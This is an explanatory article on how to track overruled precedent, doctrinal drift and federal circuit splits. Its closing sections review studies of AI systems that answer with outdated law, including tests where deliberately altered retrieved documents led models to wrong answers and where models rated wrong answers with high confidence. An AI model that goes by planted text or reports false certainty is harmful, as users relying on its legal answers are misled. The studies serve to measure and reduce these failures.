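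The method also has to start from an overruling or some other invalid decision. After June 2026, it could warn about cases that depended on *Humphrey's*, but nothing obvious would have triggered a warning about *Humphrey's* itself in 2020, when the problem was newer decisions that disagreed with its reasoning.

### Rules that courts apply without citing them

Courts often apply a rule without naming it, so tools that follow citations miss some of its uses. Article 2274 of the French Civil Code, for example, presumes that people act in good faith. A court may apply it by writing that a growing rent debt does not prove bad faith, without mentioning the article. A researcher who counts only explicit citations could then conclude that courts had stopped using a rule they still apply.

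*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* measures how hard it is to find passages that reflect the rule in an article of law without citing it. The research team collected 182,155 decisions from French first-instance courts. They trained a program on passages that did cite an article, hiding the article numbers so that it learned to match the reasoning instead. They then used the program to search for passages that resembled an article's rule without citing it, which produced 40,566 candidate pairs of passage and article. OpenAI's o3 model accepted 4,206 of the pairs, and the team chose 1,015 of these for experts to read.

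Two legally trained annotators agreed on 66.6% of the pairs. That sounds respectable, but they would have agreed on about half by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*) = (0.666 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.33,

where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A third expert settled the 339 disputed pairs and rejected the implicit citation in 92.6% of them. Many disputes were over whether a passage applied the law or only described the facts.

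The best combination of models had an F1 score of 0.70. Ranking worked better than a yes-or-no answer. When the researchers sorted the pairs by how many models accepted them, 76% of the top 200 were real implicit citations, compared with 44% of the whole set. This is accurate enough to produce a useful reading list for a legal researcher. But o3 had already filtered the candidates, so the top hits from a raw collection of judgments might not be as accurate.

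The filter may also have removed real examples. The experts found no implicit citations in 100 of the pairs that o3 had rejected, so the rate is probably below about 3%. But o3 rejected more than 36,000 pairs, and a 3% rate would mean about 1,100 missed citations. If the share of missed citations changes over time, as judges' writing habits do, a study could show a false trend.

### Change in citation patterns

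Researchers have tried to measure doctrinal drift without waiting for a judge to describe it. One approach is to track which authorities courts cite together. If judges begin to cite an article alongside different articles than before, they may be using it for a different purpose.

*Temporal Decay of Co-Citation Predictability* (Ovcharov, 2026) applied this idea to 396 million citations of legal codes in 101 million Ukrainian court decisions. For each decision, a program hid one cited article and ranked its guesses for that article based on the others cited. It scored 1 if the right article came first, 1/2 if second, 1/10 if tenth, and so on. The average of these scores is the mean reciprocal rank.

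On a fixed set of articles, the average fell from 0.43 in 2012 to 0.29 in 2024, a drop of 33%. In a stricter test that built the program's citation table from half of each year's cases and scored it on the other half, the drop was 47%. Starting from 2012 exaggerates the decline because that year was a peak. From either 2010 or 2014, the average on the fixed articles fell by only about a fifth.

The cause is less clear. Citation patterns in criminal procedure stayed stable, while predictability for the Civil Code fell from 0.35 to 0.15. Ukraine's 2017 judicial reform introduced new procedural codes, and the number of cases also grew. Legislation may therefore explain much of the change, in which case the measure has largely detected the effects of new legislation rather than a shift in judge-made law.

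### Change in word use

A second approach follows the words. A language model can turn each use of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that uses in similar contexts get similar lists. Averaging the embeddings for a period gives a rough summary of how judges used the word then. Cosine similarity compares two such averages **a** and **b** by the angle between them, and equals 1 when they point the same way:

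cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

Two random samples from the same year will also differ a little. A researcher can estimate this noise by splitting each period's texts in half and measuring the distance between the halves. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are those distances for the two periods, then

net drift = 1 − cos(**a**, **b**) − (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a word's average is (0.8, 0.6) in the 1960s and (0.6, 0.8) in the 1970s. Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the raw drift is 0.04. If the halves of each decade differ by 0.03 and 0.01, the net drift is 0.02. If they differ by 0.05 and 0.03, the net drift is zero, and the apparent change is no larger than the noise.

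In the Ukrainian study, Ovcharov also measured raw drift for 116 code articles, using 50 passages that cited each article in 2012 and 50 from 2024. The mean cosine distance was 0.043. Ovcharov calls this a "4.3% semantic shift", but a cosine distance is not a percentage of meaning. Ovcharov also did not subtract the differences between passages from the same year. Averaging 50 passages should remove much of the noise, so some of the 0.043 is probably real, but nobody can say how much.

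The reported averages do not fit Ovcharov's conclusion that civil procedure drifted twice as fast as criminal law. They were 0.046 for civil procedure, 0.042 for criminal procedure and 0.039 for the Criminal Code. The 2017 reform also reorganized civil procedure, among other areas. If the new code gave old article numbers to different rules, the comparison partly measures renumbering.

Wang (2025), in *AETAS*, took more care over noise when checking whether drift is stable. Using the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, from 1674 to 1913, Wang trained one embedding per word for each period, rotated the periods into a common space, and subtracted the split-half difference, averaged over 20 random splits. Wang also varied the random starting point and the reference period.

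The word "justice" had the largest raw drift, 0.57 between the 1750s and the 1850s. Its relative position held up well under most of these checks. A harder test shuffled the dates on the texts to see how much drift would appear by chance. For every word and period, at least 18% of the shuffles gave as much drift as the real dates did, so none of the shifts was clearly distinguishable from chance. Wang treats this test as conservative, but a tracker still should not raise an alarm based on a raw drift figure alone.

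The measured size of a shift can also depend on the method. "Transportation", the sentence of exile to a colony, had a raw drift of 0.53 in Wang's main analysis and 0.14 in a version that updated a single model from one period to the next. The word appeared 2,283 times in the 1750s and 62 times in the 1850s, so there is little evidence for either figure.

**US opinions.** *Coupled Usage–Sense Processes* (Ezoe and Hisano, 2026) is the most relevant study for American precedent. It covers 258,480 uses of 60 legal words in 100,473 opinions, grouped by decade from the 1950s to the 2020s. Its method is more complex than the formula above. It sorts each decade's uses of a word into clusters, matches the clusters of neighboring decades as closely as possible overall, and adds up how far the uses moved. It then retrieves passages from the clusters that contributed to the change, so that a person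 can read them.

The words "privacy" and "expectation" both changed most between the 1960s and the 1970s. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court extended the constitutional protection against searches to a private telephone call, and courts soon began asking whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy". The retrieved passages match this history, since older uses of "expectation" concern matters such as being paid and newer ones concern police searches.

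The evidence of a turning point is stronger for "expectation" than for "privacy". Ezoe and Hisano compared each word's seven steps between decades and counted how many standard deviations the largest step was above that word's average. The result was 2.20 for "expectation" and 1.43 for "privacy". Seven random values from a bell curve would have a largest value of about 1.4 on this scale, so the score for "privacy" is no evidence of a turning point. Their threshold of 1.2, which 53 of the 60 words passed, is below that chance value. They had no list of known turning points to test against, and they present the threshold as descriptive.

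*Katz* is also an easy test case, because it was already well known. A lawyer could have read the decision in 1967, while the word-use measure could show nothing until there were years of later opinions to analyze. The measure is more promising for changes that were not stated in any prominent case, but those are the hardest to verify.

### Change in outcomes on similar facts

The third approach is to check whether people with similar disputes now get different results. This is closest to what a client wants to know. Even *Humphrey's* and *Slaughter*, which involve the same office and the same statutory words but have opposite results, differ in their facts. By 2026, the FTC enforced about 80 statutes, wrote binding regulations and collected civil penalties in the billions of dollars. The majority in *Slaughter* thought the commission had exercised executive power even in 1935, but someone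 who disagreed could attribute the different result to the agency's growth.

When many cases are compared, a change in the mix of disputes causes a similar problem. Suppose plaintiffs win 80% of strong cases and 20% of weak ones, both before and after some date. If 70 of 100 early cases are strong, plaintiffs win 62 of the 100. If only 30 of 100 later cases are strong, plaintiffs win 38, even though the law has not changed.

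The mix of cases often shifts because the law has changed. Once lawyers learn that courts have become hostile to a kind of claim, they settle the weaker cases or never file them. The remaining cases are stronger, so the win rate may hardly move even though the rule has changed. A careful comparison therefore has to match cases on their facts, but the choice of which facts to match usually depends on the legal rule under study.

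### When the words and the rule part ways

All three measures can mislead, word use most easily. At the Old Bailey, a title such as "Mr." preceded 0.7% of the uses of "justice" in the 1750s and at least 77% by the 1850s. Much of the word's movement was toward judges' names, which is unrelated to what counted as a crime. Wang still found a drift of 0.51 after removing the titled uses, so titles don't explain all of the movement, but the rest may not be a change in law.

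Soni, Lerman and Eisenstein (2020), in *Follow the Leader*, compared the oldest and newest 500,000 documents in a collection of 3.85 million American opinions. They had to filter out the names of parties and judges, because the contexts in which names appear change with events rather than with meaning. They also found that opinions using the newer senses of words tended to receive more citations. That could help a tracker choose which opinions to read first, though it does not show that the new usage caused the extra citations.

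The shift in "privacy" has a similar weakness. Part of the shift was from opinions about private lawsuits for invasion of privacy to opinions about searches. If courts hear more search cases, the average use of the word changes even if the rules for those lawsuits stay the same.

The opposite error, missing a change in doctrine, is more dangerous because the wording does not reveal the change. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court observed that the dividing line from *Humphrey's* "remained intact" for decades. Judges kept distinguishing executive from non-executive power, but they classified more and more activities as executive. *Slaughter* did not change the text of the FTC statute.

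A tracker is more likely to detect this if it records both the test and what courts apply it to. In this example, it would list each government activity, how a court classified it, and when. Courts classified enforcing the law against particular parties as "quasi-judicial" in 1935 and executive in 1976, and filling in the details of a general standard as "quasi-legislative" in 1935 and executive in 1983. By 1983, the record would have shown that the distinction protecting the FTC had largely disappeared, although the case was still "binding" on lower courts and the Court did not overrule it for another 43 years.

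## Finding and recording circuit splits

A *circuit split* is a disagreement between federal courts of appeals on a question of federal law. The conflicting rulings can all be good law at once, each in its own circuit, so a tracker that gives every case a single national status cannot record the split.

### Why circuits disagree

Each court of appeals binds only its own circuit, and its panels generally have to follow earlier panels' decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) points out that this can keep a disagreement going until the Supreme Court, Congress or the full circuit court changes one side's rule. Some circuits also have shortcuts. In the Seventh Circuit, a panel can overrule an earlier decision if it circulates its draft to all the active judges and a majority doesn't vote to rehear the issue.

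Splits are common when a question is new. *The Path of Law* (Taboni 2025) collects more than 1,300 decisions in which a court of appeals faced a question that its circuit had never decided. About 35% of the questions produced a split. Former law clerks told Taboni that this uncertainty often follows a shock, such as a new statute, a recent Supreme Court ruling or unfamiliar facts. After *Loper Bright*, for example, circuits soon disagreed about which old holdings the ruling protects.

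### Most splits last

In *Legal Uniformity in American Courts*, Beim and Rader (2019) measured how often the Supreme Court ends a split. They started from the *Seton Hall Circuit Review*, which publishes summaries of new splits, and built a dataset of 136 splits that arose between 2005 and 2013. For each one, they identified every circuit involved, the decisions that first set each circuit's rule (692 in all), and the later decisions that applied those rules (2,627).

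The Supreme Court resolved 43 of the 136 splits, or about a third, usually within three years. After that, the chance of resolution did not rise with time, and the unresolved splits kept producing lawsuits. The Court was more likely to step in when several circuits had disagreed in quick succession, when judges had dissented, or when the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, asked for review. Courts had acknowledged every split in the sample, so the rate may be lower for splits that no judge has pointed out. A tracker should treat a split that is five years old as a lasting difference between regions.

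The Supreme Court has little room for more of these cases. It decided 68 argued cases in its 2024 term, while the twelve regional courts of appeals published 3,420 precedential opinions in the 2025 fiscal year. Congress can end a split by amending the statute, but it rarely responds to appeals court decisions. Lindquist and Yalof, whose count the Congressional Research Service cites, found that Congress passed a law to overrule or codify such a decision in 65 instances between 1990 and 1998.

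In *Resolving Circuit Splits*, an essay in the *Yale Law & Policy Review*, Rinder (2026) wants Congress to do more to resolve splits, perhaps by settling a series of them in one bill. Rinder also suggests that members of Congress file briefs explaining what a statute means, but concedes that today's members may not know what an earlier Congress intended. Courts could ignore such a brief but would have to follow a new statute.

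Before *Loper Bright*, *Brand X* allowed agencies to end a circuit split by adopting their own reading of an ambiguous statute. Now they can do so only if Congress gave them the power to decide the question.

### A list of splits from 2025

The Congressional Research Service lists 97 splits that arose or widened in 2025 and were still unresolved in July 2026. Its staff reviewed every reported federal appellate decision from 2025 and chose those likely to interest lawmakers. A decision qualified only if its controlling opinion resolved a legal issue and acknowledged disagreeing with another circuit on it, so the list leaves out opinions that noted a split without taking a side. The staff did not check whether each court had described the other circuit's ruling accurately.

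The 97 entries are decisions, and some address the same legal question, so the number of distinct questions is smaller. The question of who counts as a "consumer" under the Video Privacy Protection Act appears under "Privacy" for a D.C. Circuit decision and under "Telecommunications" for a Sixth Circuit one. Three entries concern whether the federal ban on gun possession by felons is constitutional in every case. But the Ninth Circuit acknowledged two separate splits in a single case about workers at the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. A program that imports the list has to regroup the entries by question.

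Anyone recording circuit splits also has to keep the list up to date. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2026) listed 106 splits in its February edition and 97 in its later July edition. The July edition leaves out several decisions, including one that the Fifth Circuit withdrew, one that the full Sixth Circuit reversed and one that the Supreme Court vacated.

### Finding a split step by step

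For example, circuits disagree about whether the Tax Court can ever excuse a taxpayer's late petition. Most taxpayers have 90 days to file one after the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) notifies them that they owe more tax.

The program first extracts the legal question, the court's answer and the supporting passage from each opinion. For example, the Sixth Circuit held in *Oquendo v. Commissioner* (2025) that the Tax Court can excuse a late petition. The program should take the court's name from court records, not from another source's citation. The Congressional Research Service correctly lists *Johnson v. Manitowoc County*, a Wisconsin case, under the Seventh Circuit, but its citation there reads "9th Cir." A program that relied on that citation would attribute the decision to the Ninth Circuit and wrongly record a conflict within that circuit.

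The next step is to group decisions that answer the same question. Comparing every opinion with every other produces too many false alarms. One year's 3,420 precedential opinions form

3,420 × 3,419 / 2 ≈ 5.8 million pairs.

If the program wrongly reported a conflict in one of every 10,000 pairs, it would produce about 585 false splits, six times as many as the real ones on the 2025 list. It also has to search old opinions. In a 2025 dispute over who must prove that a suit belongs in a particular district, the Sixth Circuit pointed to a possible conflict with a 1947 Eighth Circuit decision. Grouping opinions by the statutory section they interpret removes most irrelevant pairs, though one section can raise several questions.

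Third, the program checks whether the answers would lead to different results on the same facts. Suppose a taxpayer spends the 90 days in a coma and files five days late. The Second, Third and Sixth Circuits would let the Tax Court consider excusing the delay, but the Seventh and Ninth would not, so the conflict is real.

Comparing only who won each case can miss a split. For example, circuits disagree about whether the Constitution requires the government to pay for property that police damage. The Seventh Circuit has ruled out compensation altogether, while the Ninth rules it out only if the damage was reasonable and necessary for public safety. The owners lost in all the cases cited on both sides, so the outcomes match. To detect the difference, the program would need to apply both rules to a hypothetical case, such as one in which officers wreck a shop for no good reason.

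Fourth, it discards dicta and non-precedential opinions. Filtering out non-precedential opinions is easy and removes a great deal, because only about 14% of the regional courts' 24,318 rulings on the merits in the 2025 fiscal year were precedential opinions. Dicta are harder to identify, and the Congressional Research Service acknowledges that it may be unclear whether a disputed point was critical to a court's decision. Courts can also leave a question undecided. In *United States v. Harrison* (2025), the Tenth Circuit criticized the Fifth Circuit's reasoning about a ban on gun possession by drug users, but sent the case back to the trial court without finally deciding whether the ban was constitutional as applied to the defendant. The record should list the Tenth Circuit's answer to that question as "open".

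Finally, the program checks for later rulings by the full circuit court or the Supreme Court. It has to keep checking because a court can reinstate even a vacated decision. For example, the Supreme Court vacated *United States v. Dubois*, an Eleventh Circuit decision upholding the felon gun ban, and the Eleventh Circuit reinstated it in 2025. The note "cert. denied" after a case means only that the Supreme Court declined to hear it, not that the Court approved the result.

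Some splits also have an outdated side. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit disagreed with five other circuits about whether a demand for penalties under the Clean Water Act keeps a lawsuit alive after the polluter gets a permit. The five earlier rulings date from 1989 to 1997, and the Ninth Circuit noted that they came before an important Supreme Court decision on when lawsuits become moot. The record should note that panels in those circuits may now abandon the old rulings, but it should still list them as binding until a court does so.

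### Unreliable claims of conflict

Programs can find many acknowledged splits by searching for statements of disagreement with another circuit. An unacknowledged split requires the whole procedure because no judge has compared the decisions. The later court may not have known about the earlier ruling. Judges on the same panel can also disagree about whether a split exists. In a 2025 arbitration case, a dissenting Tenth Circuit judge argued that the majority had departed from other circuits, and the majority replied that the cases cited were distinguishable or irrelevant. "Disputed" would be a better label for such a case than "split" or "no split".

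The thousands of petitions asking the Supreme Court to hear a case are an unreliable source of labels for circuit splits. Lawyers know that the Court favors cases involving splits, so petitioners have good reason to claim one and their opponents have good reason to deny it. Rinder quotes figures that Beim and Rader took from a study of petitions filed in the 1986 to 1993 terms. More than half alleged a conflict, but the Court's law clerks considered only 14% of those conflicts genuine. If the clerks were right, a program that accepted every alleged split would have a precision of 14%. The clerks may have been too strict, since their job was to help the justices choose cases, not to list every disagreement.

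The Court's decision to take a case is also a poor label for whether a split exists. The Court granted only about 16% of the petitions that the clerks thought involved a genuine conflict, so a program that treated a refusal as "no split" would miss most of those conflicts.

The Supreme Court's opinions are a more reliable source, because they often explain why the Court took the case. *Which Splits?*, an article in the *California Law Review*, analyzes these explanations from 1925 to 2022. If the Court writes that it agreed to hear a case to resolve a conflict, a program can fairly safely record that the conflict existed. Rinder wants the Court to say so every time, which would help people who track splits as well as the public. But these explanations cover only the splits that the Court chose to take up, and *Which Splits?* finds that the Court pays special attention to disagreements about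 statutes. A program trained on these explanations might do worse on other kinds of splits.

### Storing a conflict as a link

*Falkor-IRAC* (Bose, 2026) describes a prototype for Indian law that records conflicts explicitly. In India, two benches of the same size can give opposite answers, and a larger bench may later settle the matter. A language model reads each judgment and extracts its issue, rule, analysis and conclusion (IRAC). The program stores the cases as points in a graph and connects conflicting ones with a "conflicts with" link. A "resolved by" link shows that a larger bench has settled the question.

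When someone asks a question, a language model drafts an answer from cases in the graph, and a separate checker looks up the cases the answer cites. If two of them have an unresolved conflict, the program gives the answer with a warning and a low confidence rating, so the user knows that the law is divided.

Bose did not measure how well the program detects conflicts, because that requires pairs of judgments labeled by people. The tests used 51 Supreme Court judgments and ten questions. Seven questions timed out on an ordinary computer, and the program declined to give a verified answer to two others. It answered the last with two citations, both to cases in the graph. In a separate test, the checker recognized eight real cases and rejected two invented citations. Looking up a case is much easier than detecting a conflict between two judgments. If the language model fails to add a conflict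 link when it reads the judgments, the checker may approve an answer that relies on only one side.

An American version would also need a warning other than a low confidence rating. A district judge in Ohio has to follow the Sixth Circuit even when the Seventh disagrees, so a low rating would mislead someone who only needs to know the rule in Ohio. The link between two conflicting US cases should show where each one is binding.

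There is no well-known test of how well programs detect splits in US opinions at scale. The Congressional Research Service's list could provide material for one. Developers could delete the sentences in which courts acknowledge a split and see whether a program still finds the conflict. To measure false alarms, they would also need pairs of opinions that appear to conflict but don't.

### One split and four states

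The National Labor Relations Board decides whether employers have broken federal labor law. Circuits disagree about what the Board can make an employer pay for illegally firing someone. In *Hiran Management v. NLRB* (2025), the Fifth Circuit held that the Board can order lost wages and related costs, but not compensation for every foreseeable loss. It agreed with the Third Circuit and disagreed with the Ninth.

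Suppose a restaurant chain uses an AI agent for personnel work in New Jersey, Texas, California and Illinois. Its record of the split might look like this.

| Circuit | Can the Board order payment for all foreseeable losses? | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Third (New Jersey) | No | The Fifth Circuit cited this ruling as agreeing with its own |
| Fifth (Texas) | No | *Hiran*, 2025 |
| Ninth (California) | Yes | The court has replaced its first opinion with an amended one; the Supreme Court declined to review the case on June 15, 2026 |
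| Seventh (Illinois) | Not yet checked | The 2025 list omits rulings that agree with a listed decision, so a missing circuit may still have ruled |

Suppose a manager in Texas asks the agent to fire three cooks for jointly demanding better pay. The firing would be illegal in all four states, because the circuits disagree only about the remedy, so a law-following AI should refuse in any of them. An agent that remembered only that the Fifth Circuit "limits employers' liability" might fire the cooks.

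The split matters if a manager has already fired someone and the company asks what it may owe. If a cook in California lost $10,000 in wages and, as a foreseeable result, a car worth $4,000, the Board could order the company to pay $14,000 under the Ninth Circuit's rule, but only $10,000 under the Fifth Circuit's.

The Ninth Circuit's rule might not apply, even though the firing happened in California. The National Labor Relations Act lets a party challenge a Board order in the circuit where the alleged violation occurred, in any circuit where that party lives or does business, or in the D.C. Circuit. The chain does business in Texas, so it could ask the Fifth Circuit to review an order about the California cook. The agent should therefore report both figures and explain which courts could hear the case.

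Other statutes leave less choice. An individual's appeal from the Tax Court normally goes to the circuit where the taxpayer lived when filing the petition, even if the agent runs on a server in another state. A tracker needs to store each statute's venue rule with the split, because where someone acts does not always determine which circuit's law applies.

### When an agency declines to follow a court

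The Board issues its order before a court of appeals reviews it, and the rule the Board applies may differ from the one the court would apply. *Agency Nonacquiescence* (Barczewski, 2023) explains that when a court rejects an agency's reading of the law, the agency has to decide whether to adopt the court's reading in future cases. An agency that keeps its own reading, which lawyers call *nonacquiescence*, must still obey the judgment in the case it lost. The Board claimed the freedom to keep its own reading as early as the 1940s and has used it intermittently since.

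Under the ordinary rules of precedent, *Hiran* does not bind other circuits. The Board could therefore continue to order full compensation for workers in Illinois, which is in the Seventh Circuit, and defend its orders there. If the Seventh Circuit has not ruled on the question, the agent has no binding rule to apply.

Nonacquiescence is harder to justify within the circuit that ruled against the agency. Estreicher and Revesz (1989) call it "intracircuit" when an agency refuses to follow the case law of the court of appeals that will review its decision under the venue rules. Courts have rejected this practice. But the Board's cases seldom have only one possible reviewing court, because a party challenging an order can always go to the D.C. Circuit. Even in a case about a firing in Texas, the Board can argue that it does not know which circuit's law will apply.

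For a cook fired in Texas with the same losses, the agent therefore needs to predict what both the Board and the Fifth Circuit would do. If the Board keeps its broader view, it will order $14,000. If the chain then takes the case to the Fifth Circuit, the court should reduce the award to $10,000. The Board needs a court to enforce its orders, so the chain does not have to pay the extra $4,000 immediately, but litigating over it could cost more than that.

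The Board could also reverse its position and accept *Hiran* nationwide. Workers in California might then stop receiving the extra compensation, even though the Ninth Circuit still allows the Board to order it. A tracker that covered only court decisions would miss this change.

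## Why AI systems answer with outdated law

An AI system may rely on other sources even if a tracker correctly records every overruling and circuit split. People who ask a chatbot a legal question seldom supply the opinions that settle it, so the model uses what it learned in training or documents it finds. Either can lead it to a rule that courts or legislatures have abandoned.

### Training stops at a date

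A language model learns from text written before some date, its training cutoff. A model with a cutoff in May 2026 would have learned that *Humphrey's Executor* was binding precedent, because the Supreme Court did not overrule it until June 29.

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, measured this problem with German statutes. They had a language model write questions whose answers depend on which version of a statute applies, and legally trained reviewers kept 312 of the 697 drafts. Of the 312 questions, 115 depend on amendments made after November 1, 2024, too late for ChatGPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 to have learned them in training. In one, a tenant emails a landlord in February 2025 to object to the end of a lease. An objection by email is valid, but before January 1, 2025 the tenant would have needed to send a signed letter.

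Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of these questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. These figures overstate the models' ability, because many questions have only two possible outcomes and a model can guess correctly. Neither model gave fully correct reasoning for any answer. The prompt told them to decline if they lacked enough information. Claude declined 22 times and ChatGPT never did.

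### Old rules have more text behind them

A model with a later training cutoff could still reproduce an old rule, even if it was trained on the decision that ended it. A rule that lasted forty years is stated in forty years of opinions, articles and textbooks, while the newer decision may appear in only a few recent documents.

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Stanford researchers Dahl, Magesh and colleagues tested what four models, now long superseded, remembered about federal cases without a legal database. In one task, the researchers named each of 279 Supreme Court decisions that the Court had expressly overruled and asked for the year it was overruled. This mainly tested memory for dates, since the question revealed that the case was no longer good law and an answer one year off counted as wrong.

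The reverse task is more informative. When the researchers asked what year the Court had overruled a case it never overruled, the models often gave a year. Llama 2 usually rejected the false premise, but it also tended to deny that real cases existed.

Across all the tasks with checkable answers, ChatGPT 4 gave false information 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The models did best on famous Supreme Court cases and on those from the 1950s and 1960s, and worst on the oldest and newest. They may do poorly on new cases because they need a lot of later discussion to learn a case well, though training cutoffs could explain part of it.

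In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) call the tendency to rely on older material "precedent overfitting". They tested ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI on 60 Indian contract disputes, ten of which concerned a 2018 statute that limited judges' discretion to refuse *specific performance*, an order to carry out a contract. ChatGPT answered seven of the ten correctly, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. A training cutoff is unlikely to explain the errors, because the statute was years old when they ran the test in early 2026.

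On the ten cases about damages and contract terms, which did not involve the 2018 changes, the systems scored eight, seven and six. Each scored only one case lower on the amended law. This is weak evidence for precedent overfitting, which John and colleagues offer only as a hypothesis.

Their findings about confidence are more useful. Each system rated its confidence from 1 to 10. All 19 of Meta AI's wrong answers had a rating of at least 9, as did nine of Perplexity's 14 and four of ChatGPT's seven. The prompt may have inflated the ratings, since it asked for a definitive verdict from a senior judge. Still, a high rating doesn't show that the law in an answer is current.

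One of the ten disputes depended on a change in case law. In 2022 India's Supreme Court held that the 2018 statute did not apply to earlier contracts, but in late 2024 it recalled that judgment, which left the question open. Meta AI treated the question as settled and rated its confidence 10 out of 10.

### A valid case can repeat an overruled rule

To avoid these failures, legal research tools give the model documents from a database. But the search usually ranks documents by how closely their text matches the question, and an overruled opinion matches as well as it did before. A reader also can't tell from the text of *Albrecht* that the Supreme Court overruled it 29 years later.

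AI systems may also be more likely to rely on old landmark cases. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on a "Matthew effect", in which systems favor frequently cited precedents over ones that fit the question better. An overruled landmark is also quoted in many later opinions, so a search can retrieve its rule without retrieving the case itself.

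In the second Stanford study, *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked LexisNexis' Lexis+ AI about the constitutional test for abortion restrictions. It gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in *Dobbs* in 2022. The answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned and that carried a positive Shepard's signal. *Reynolds* described the *Casey* test, and the tool repeated it as current law.

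That exchange was a trial run. For the main test, the researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before using them. Seventy depended on place or time, including questions about circuit splits, overturned cases and new developments. A response counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. Hallucination rates were slightly higher on questions that depended on place or time, but were also substantial on general legal research, so outdated law was only part of the problem. The tests took place between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterward.

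Some of the mistakes occurred even when the tool had found the overruling decision. Lexis+ AI described *Arturo D.*, a California precedent on vehicle searches, as good law and supported this by citing *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled it.

### Models rarely doubt the text they receive

A model that retrieves an outdated document could in principle recognize the problem from what it already knows. Molfetta and colleagues tested this with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of European Union laws. In each pair, one law affects the other, for example by repealing it, making it obsolete or extending its validity. Seven models answered from memory, then with the correct documents, and then with documents the researchers had altered to suggest a wrong answer, sometimes by changing the date a law took effect.

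The open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B scored 63% from memory, 93% with the correct documents and 13% with the altered ones. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the altered text led the model to wrong answers, including on questions it could have answered from memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 98% with the correct documents and 14% with the altered ones. The instructions allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading.

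Altered text is a harsher test than an outdated database because the researchers designed it to mislead. But an overruled opinion has a similar effect on a reader, since it is authoritative and relevant but wrong about current law. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are more vulnerable in law than in medicine, but their figures support this for only three of the seven models. The other four did worse with altered medical texts than with altered legal texts.

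### New law applied to old facts

Systems also make the opposite mistake of applying today's statute to events that an earlier version governs. In one of Prior and colleagues' questions, a German police officer orders a blood test for a drunk-driving suspect in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one is available. The order was unlawful at the time, but a change that August let the police order such tests themselves, so a model that applies the current statute gets the answer wrong.

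*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) examined 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cited at least one provision that lawmakers had since amended or repealed. The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court. Not all of these changes would affect an answer. Of the 759 questions in the paper's benchmark that involve amended provisions, 331 concern changes of wording that left the rule the same.

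The benchmark has 1,670 questions drawn from real decisions. Three language models grade the answers from 0 to 10 using the rubric for Thailand's bar examination. In one case, a woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a payment from the social security fund. The court refused in 2014 because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. The statute has listed them since 2015, so a model that uses the current text reaches the opposite result.

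The researchers gave 13 open-weight models either the current text of the law or the text in force when the court decided. With the current text, scores were 0.25 points lower on questions about amended provisions and 0.79 points lower on questions about repealed provisions, which often had no current text. Among the amended provisions, scores fell by 0.45 points where the amendment had changed the rule and did not fall where it had changed only the wording, which is good evidence that the change in the rule caused the loss.

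These losses are small compared with those from the models' other mistakes. Even with the correct historical text, the best of the 13 models scored only 5.8. Among 33 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, the best scored 7.8 on a subset of 500 of these questions when it could search the law in force at the time.

**Most legal benchmarks don't grade whether a model used the right version of the law.** Akarajaradwong and colleagues also examined 53 benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and concluded that none does, although Prior and colleagues' benchmark, which is on their list, scores this separately. A test that checks only the section number gives full marks to a model that cites the right section but applies the wrong version. In the Thai experiment, the models' citation scores hardly changed when they read outdated text.

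Answer keys also become outdated. Two years after the same group built its first Thai benchmark, 2.3% of the citations in its main set no longer matched current law. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) recommend in *Position* labeling every test question with the date for which its answer is correct. They treat reliance on an obsolete, amended, overruled or suspended rule as a separate type of failure, because checking that a source exists and is on topic will not catch it.

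### Which findings apply to case law

Most of these newer tests concern statutes, and Prior and colleagues leave open whether their results hold in common-law countries. The effect of a training cutoff should also apply to case law, because the training data cannot include decisions issued after the cutoff. Models' tendency to rely on the text they are given should apply too, since the *Reynolds* example shows it with a judicial opinion.

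The statute tests may well understate the problem for case law, because outdated precedents are harder for a program to detect than outdated statutes. An amended statute has an old text and a new one, and publishers can record the dates when each was in force. An overruled opinion has a single text with no end date, and later courts may have rejected only part of it.

Unlike new statutes, new rulings in US civil cases also generally apply to earlier events. A system answering a question about a 2022 dispute may therefore need the statute as it stood in 2022 and current case law.

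### Filtering by date or searching the web

Prior and colleagues compared four ways of answering their questions. One used the model's memory alone, and another used open web search. Before the model read anything, the other two removed every version of a statute that was not in force on the relevant date.

In the filtered settings, a simple program extracts the date from the question, and the model identifies the statute that applies. The system then discards versions of the statute not in force on that date. One variant ranks the remaining passages by similarity to the question, and the other has the model choose sections from the statute's table of contents. The model then reads the full sections and answers.

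The table shows how often each model reached the right outcome. The questions about earlier law are the 113 that depend on a single older provision.

| Model and questions | Memory | Web search | Date filter, then similarity | Date filter, then table of contents |
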